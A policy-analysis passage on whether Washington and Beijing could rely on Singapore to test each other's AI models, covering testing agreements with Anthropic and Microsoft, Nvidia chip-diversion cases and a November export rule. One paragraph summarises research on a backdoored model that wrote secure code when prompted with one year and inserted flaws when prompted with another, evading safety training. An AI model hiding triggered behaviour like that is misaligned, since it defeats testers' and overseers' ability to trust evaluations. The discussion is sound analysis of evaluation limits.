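The timing of the case gives Beijing a further reason to settle the terms before a test begins. Four months passed between the announcement of the sale and the ban, and Meta did not cut Manus off from its data systems until June. Beijing could order the shares sold back and some of the data deleted, but it couldn't erase what Meta's engineers had learned from their new colleagues. Stolen model weights could be sent overseas within hours. China's investment rules let reviewers approve a deal on conditions that remove the threat to national security. Those rules don't cover AI tests, but officials could similarly set conditions for a test before any Singaporean engineer saw the model.

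## Whether Washington would trust Singapore's verdicts

Any terms Beijing set for a test would also have to suit Washington. If the two governments agreed on limits for AI, the United States would have to believe Singapore when it reported that a Chinese model complied. It would also have to let Singapore test American models, knowing that China would rely on the results. The US government is not known to have considered doing either. The best evidence of whether it would is what Singapore has agreed with American AI companies and how it has dealt with Washington over advanced chips.

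### Would Washington believe that a Chinese model was safe?

American officials would readily believe a report from Singapore that a Chinese model was dangerous, since CAISI has already found weak safeguards in several. They would be slower to believe a report that one was safe. Testers can prove that a model is able to plan an attack on a power grid by getting it to do so, but if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough.

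A model can also hide a dangerous behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have passed the model. American testers couldn't rule out hidden behaviour either, but they would know how thoroughly they had searched for it.

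Washington would therefore probably treat a report from Singapore as one piece of evidence and repeat the tests where it could. CAISI can repeat tests on any Chinese model with public weights. Singapore's findings would matter most for closed and unreleased models, which the United States would be least able to check itself.

Even if American officials believed a finding, they might not act on it. China's commerce ministry complained that the October ban on Chinese AI in US government agencies rested on "so-called national security concerns", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If Singapore reported that an Alibaba model wouldn't help anyone make a nerve agent, that would not reassure an official who feared that Alibaba would give users' data to the Chinese government. A clean result would matter more if the two governments had agreed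 to limit particular dangerous abilities, because Singapore would then be testing for exactly those.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft have promised

American companies have been fairly willing to work with Singapore on testing. Microsoft signed a memorandum with IMDA on 12 June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed one with Singapore's digital ministry on 14 October, the day it opened an office there. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) and *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) give its terms.

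| | Microsoft and IMDA | Anthropic and the digital ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Work on testing | They will develop ways to test models, including how safely the models work in different languages. | They will hold technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and responses to incidents. |
| Access to models | They will look for ways to get access to frontier models for testing. | The agreement covers testing and evaluation, but gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release. |
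| Other subjects | Best practices and governance frameworks | AI's economic effects and its use by businesses and government |

Microsoft has promised to look for access but has not promised to give it. It makes its own models but is not a leading developer. It also sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but presumably couldn't show Singapore another company's unreleased model without permission.

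Anthropic had done some testing with Singapore before it signed the agreement. Since 2023 the company has worked with Singaporean institutions on AI safety, including a project that looked for harmful outputs in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, it held a session with the Singapore AI Safety Institute to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating models. But a technical exchange can consist of engineers comparing methods without testing anything. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. The agreement therefore promises Singapore no more than the ability to query models that paying customers can already use.

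The US government gets more access to models than Singapore does. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before release. Britain's institute has also tested the two companies' models before release. Singapore is a valued partner for these companies but does not yet have the standing of CAISI or the British institute.

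Anthropic's plans for hosting its models may be better evidence of trust than the memorandum. Its co-founder Benjamin Mann said the company was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, though he gave no date. That presumably means running them on machines there, which would put the weights of some of the world's best models in the country. Anthropic or a cloud provider would still control the machines, and Singapore's testers would have no right to open them. But a company seriously worried about theft there would be unlikely to make such plans.

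Singapore also has money in Anthropic. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, first invested in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, Koh reports. A Chinese developer could fairly object to a tester whose government owns part of an American competitor. GIC has also invested in Chinese technology companies, including Ant Group, so it has financial interests on both sides. Any testing agreement would still need to prevent the fund's managers from seeing results that could move share prices.

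### What China would learn from a test of American models

If China relied on Singapore's tests of American models, Singapore would have to tell Beijing something about the results. A statement that a model had stayed within the agreed limit would reveal little, but Beijing could not check it. The full logs would let Chinese experts check the work, but would also show them every prompt that had got past the model's safeguards. Washington would therefore want Singapore to share far less than Beijing would.

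Constantin cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside reviewers publish. A company might reasonably want to remove working instructions for a cyberattack before publication, but Beijing would not rely on a report that an American company had been able to edit.

Singapore has no law that would force an American developer to cooperate, so it would depend almost entirely on the companies' goodwill or on orders from Washington. Even the European Union, which has such a law and a huge market, has struggled to get the documents and access its AI Office wants, including for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Constantin.

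American companies also disagree about whether to supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to those of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all three of which are on a Pentagon list. Anthropic refuses to supply Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, and has lobbied for broader export controls. OpenAI's and Google's sales already let Chinese companies question some released American models at length, so Beijing would learn little from a Singapore report on those models that it couldn't find out itself. Washington would have much more reason to object to tests of unreleased models. Its June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's best models to US nationals suggests that it would be prepared to block such tests.

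### Chips that went missing

Singapore's reputation in Washington has suffered mainly because of chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but companies there used only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. This is normal for a trading hub, but it also makes it easier for a buyer in China to conceal its purchases by having them invoiced in Singapore. In January 2025, the leaders of the House committee on China urged the White House to consider strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless they cracked down on transshipment.

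A month later Singapore charged two of its citizens and a Chinese national with fraud. Prosecutors accused them of deceiving suppliers about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. Such fraud is a crime under Singapore law, so the government could bring the case without enforcing American export controls.

In the much larger case, Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). When Indonesian officials inspected one subsidiary, they found server racks with no AI chips in them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

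Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, and American officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore that June. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, which makes it very hard for them to buy American technology. Singapore gave Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning. US authorities suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Tham reports that Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

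Reports in November of her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to inquiries in Congress. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings. House Democrats began examining whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation of Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). These inquiries concern Nvidia and the Commerce Department, not Singapore's government.

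In an earlier letter to the Commerce Department, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) came closer to complaining about Singapore as a base, describing near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and executives who mostly lived in China. But he also wrote that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia once officials in the two countries began cracking down on smuggling. So even one of Congress's fiercest critics of China treated Singapore's enforcement as effective once it began.

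The diversion cases are only indirect evidence about AI testing. They suggest Singapore can't always tell who controls a company registered there, which would matter if private firms did the tests. A Chinese intelligence service could set up a testing firm with Singaporean directors and wait for a contract. Accreditation already covers a firm's finances and track record, but Washington would probably want to know about its owners and their relatives as well. Guarding one laboratory should still be easier than tracking thousands of servers across several countries, and a government institute would raise fewer doubts about ownership than a private company.

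The cases have also made Singapore doubt Washington. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). When asked on 24 November whether the United States had helped enough, Lawrence Wong said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." Prosecutors often hold back evidence while a case is open, so the refusals don't necessarily mean that Washington distrusts Singapore. But Singaporean testers would benefit from American intelligence about how a Chinese laboratory might try to deceive them, and the Megaspeed case gives them little reason to expect Washington to share it.

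### The export rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it said posed a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. The rule took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing chips into Singapore while local companies must apply.

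The rule also restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A testing team could run most Chinese models on a few servers with eight chips each, far below the threshold.

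The licences could cause more trouble for a testing centre. A laboratory run by Singapore's government would presumably need an American licence to import its chips, and Washington could delay a test by being slow to grant it. The laboratory could avoid the licence by renting computers from an American cloud company such as Amazon, but a Chinese developer would probably not want its unreleased weights on that company's machines. Chinese chips would be risky too, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules. These problems make it more attractive to test each country's models at home, on the developer's own machines.

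One part of the rule makes it slightly easier to share American models by removing a special export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. The change may not matter much in practice, because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing the category.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' export controls (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Lawrence Wong said the government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using advanced chips. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

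Two weeks after the rule, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, sounded much warmer. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he told Asian media on 1 December (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). He praised Singapore's cooperation and said trustworthy buyers would continue to get American technology.

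Helberg's statement is fair evidence that Washington wants Singapore to succeed as a partner, but it is a poor guide to whether Washington would accept Singapore's verdicts. He was talking about the security of buildings full of chips, and his reported remarks don't mention tests of AI models. He also doesn't speak for the officials who handle chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Singapore could therefore have the State Department's goodwill and still fail to persuade the officials who would decide whether to let it test an American model.

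### What reassures Washington may worry Beijing

Helberg's idea of a trusted data centre would probably alarm a Chinese laboratory. He said Washington needs to know both where a chip is and who can use it "from the other side of the world". Garekar reports that the new rule will require data centres in Singapore to check whether their clients belong to Chinese companies. An operator that meets American standards therefore knows its Chinese customers well and can tell American officials about them. This helps stop smuggling, but it also makes the data centre a bad place to keep a Chinese model's secrets.

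Lawrence Wong has tried to satisfy both Washington and Beijing by separating Singapore's law from America's. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said in Canberra on 24 November, adding that Singapore was working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The distinction matters for sovereignty, but it may not comfort Beijing, because a Chinese engineer whose model is on a server in Singapore would worry more about American inspectors in the building than about Singaporean ones.

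If Singapore barred American inspectors from a testing centre, gave Chinese engineers a permanent place in it or joined China's AI organisation, Beijing would have more reason to trust the centre, but Washington would have more reason to suspect it. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could impose broader trade restrictions on them, so Singapore would risk those restrictions as well as the loss of a testing contract.

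Singapore has so far suffered little for helping Washington. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and threatened countermeasures. Both ministries again criticised only Washington. On 17 November, Lawrence Wong offered to help American inspectors. Three days later, Xi told him that China and Singapore should trust each other.

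Working with China has not visibly hurt Singapore in Washington either. Helberg praised Singapore nine days after it and China announced that they had finished mapping their AI frameworks. He may not have known about the mapping or may not have cared, but both explanations suggest that Singapore can safely compare documents with a Chinese institute.

Other steps have also not hurt Singapore's relations with either government. In June 2018 it hosted the summit between Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, who arrived on an aircraft lent by China. In late 2024 IMDA ran an exercise in which teams from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for cultural bias in language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Neither government is known to have complained. The exercise is the closest thing to a precedent for Chinese participants testing American models under Singapore's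 supervision, though the models were already public and the subject was stereotypes rather than weapons.

A centre that held secret models would need a promise that no outside government could enter it or demand its records. None of these steps required such a promise. Singapore could put the promise in a treaty and give the centre legal immunity, as countries do for embassies and many international organisations. Beijing would be unlikely to send a model without that promise. Washington would have to accept that its export inspectors could not visit a building in Singapore full of advanced chips, with Chinese engineers inside.
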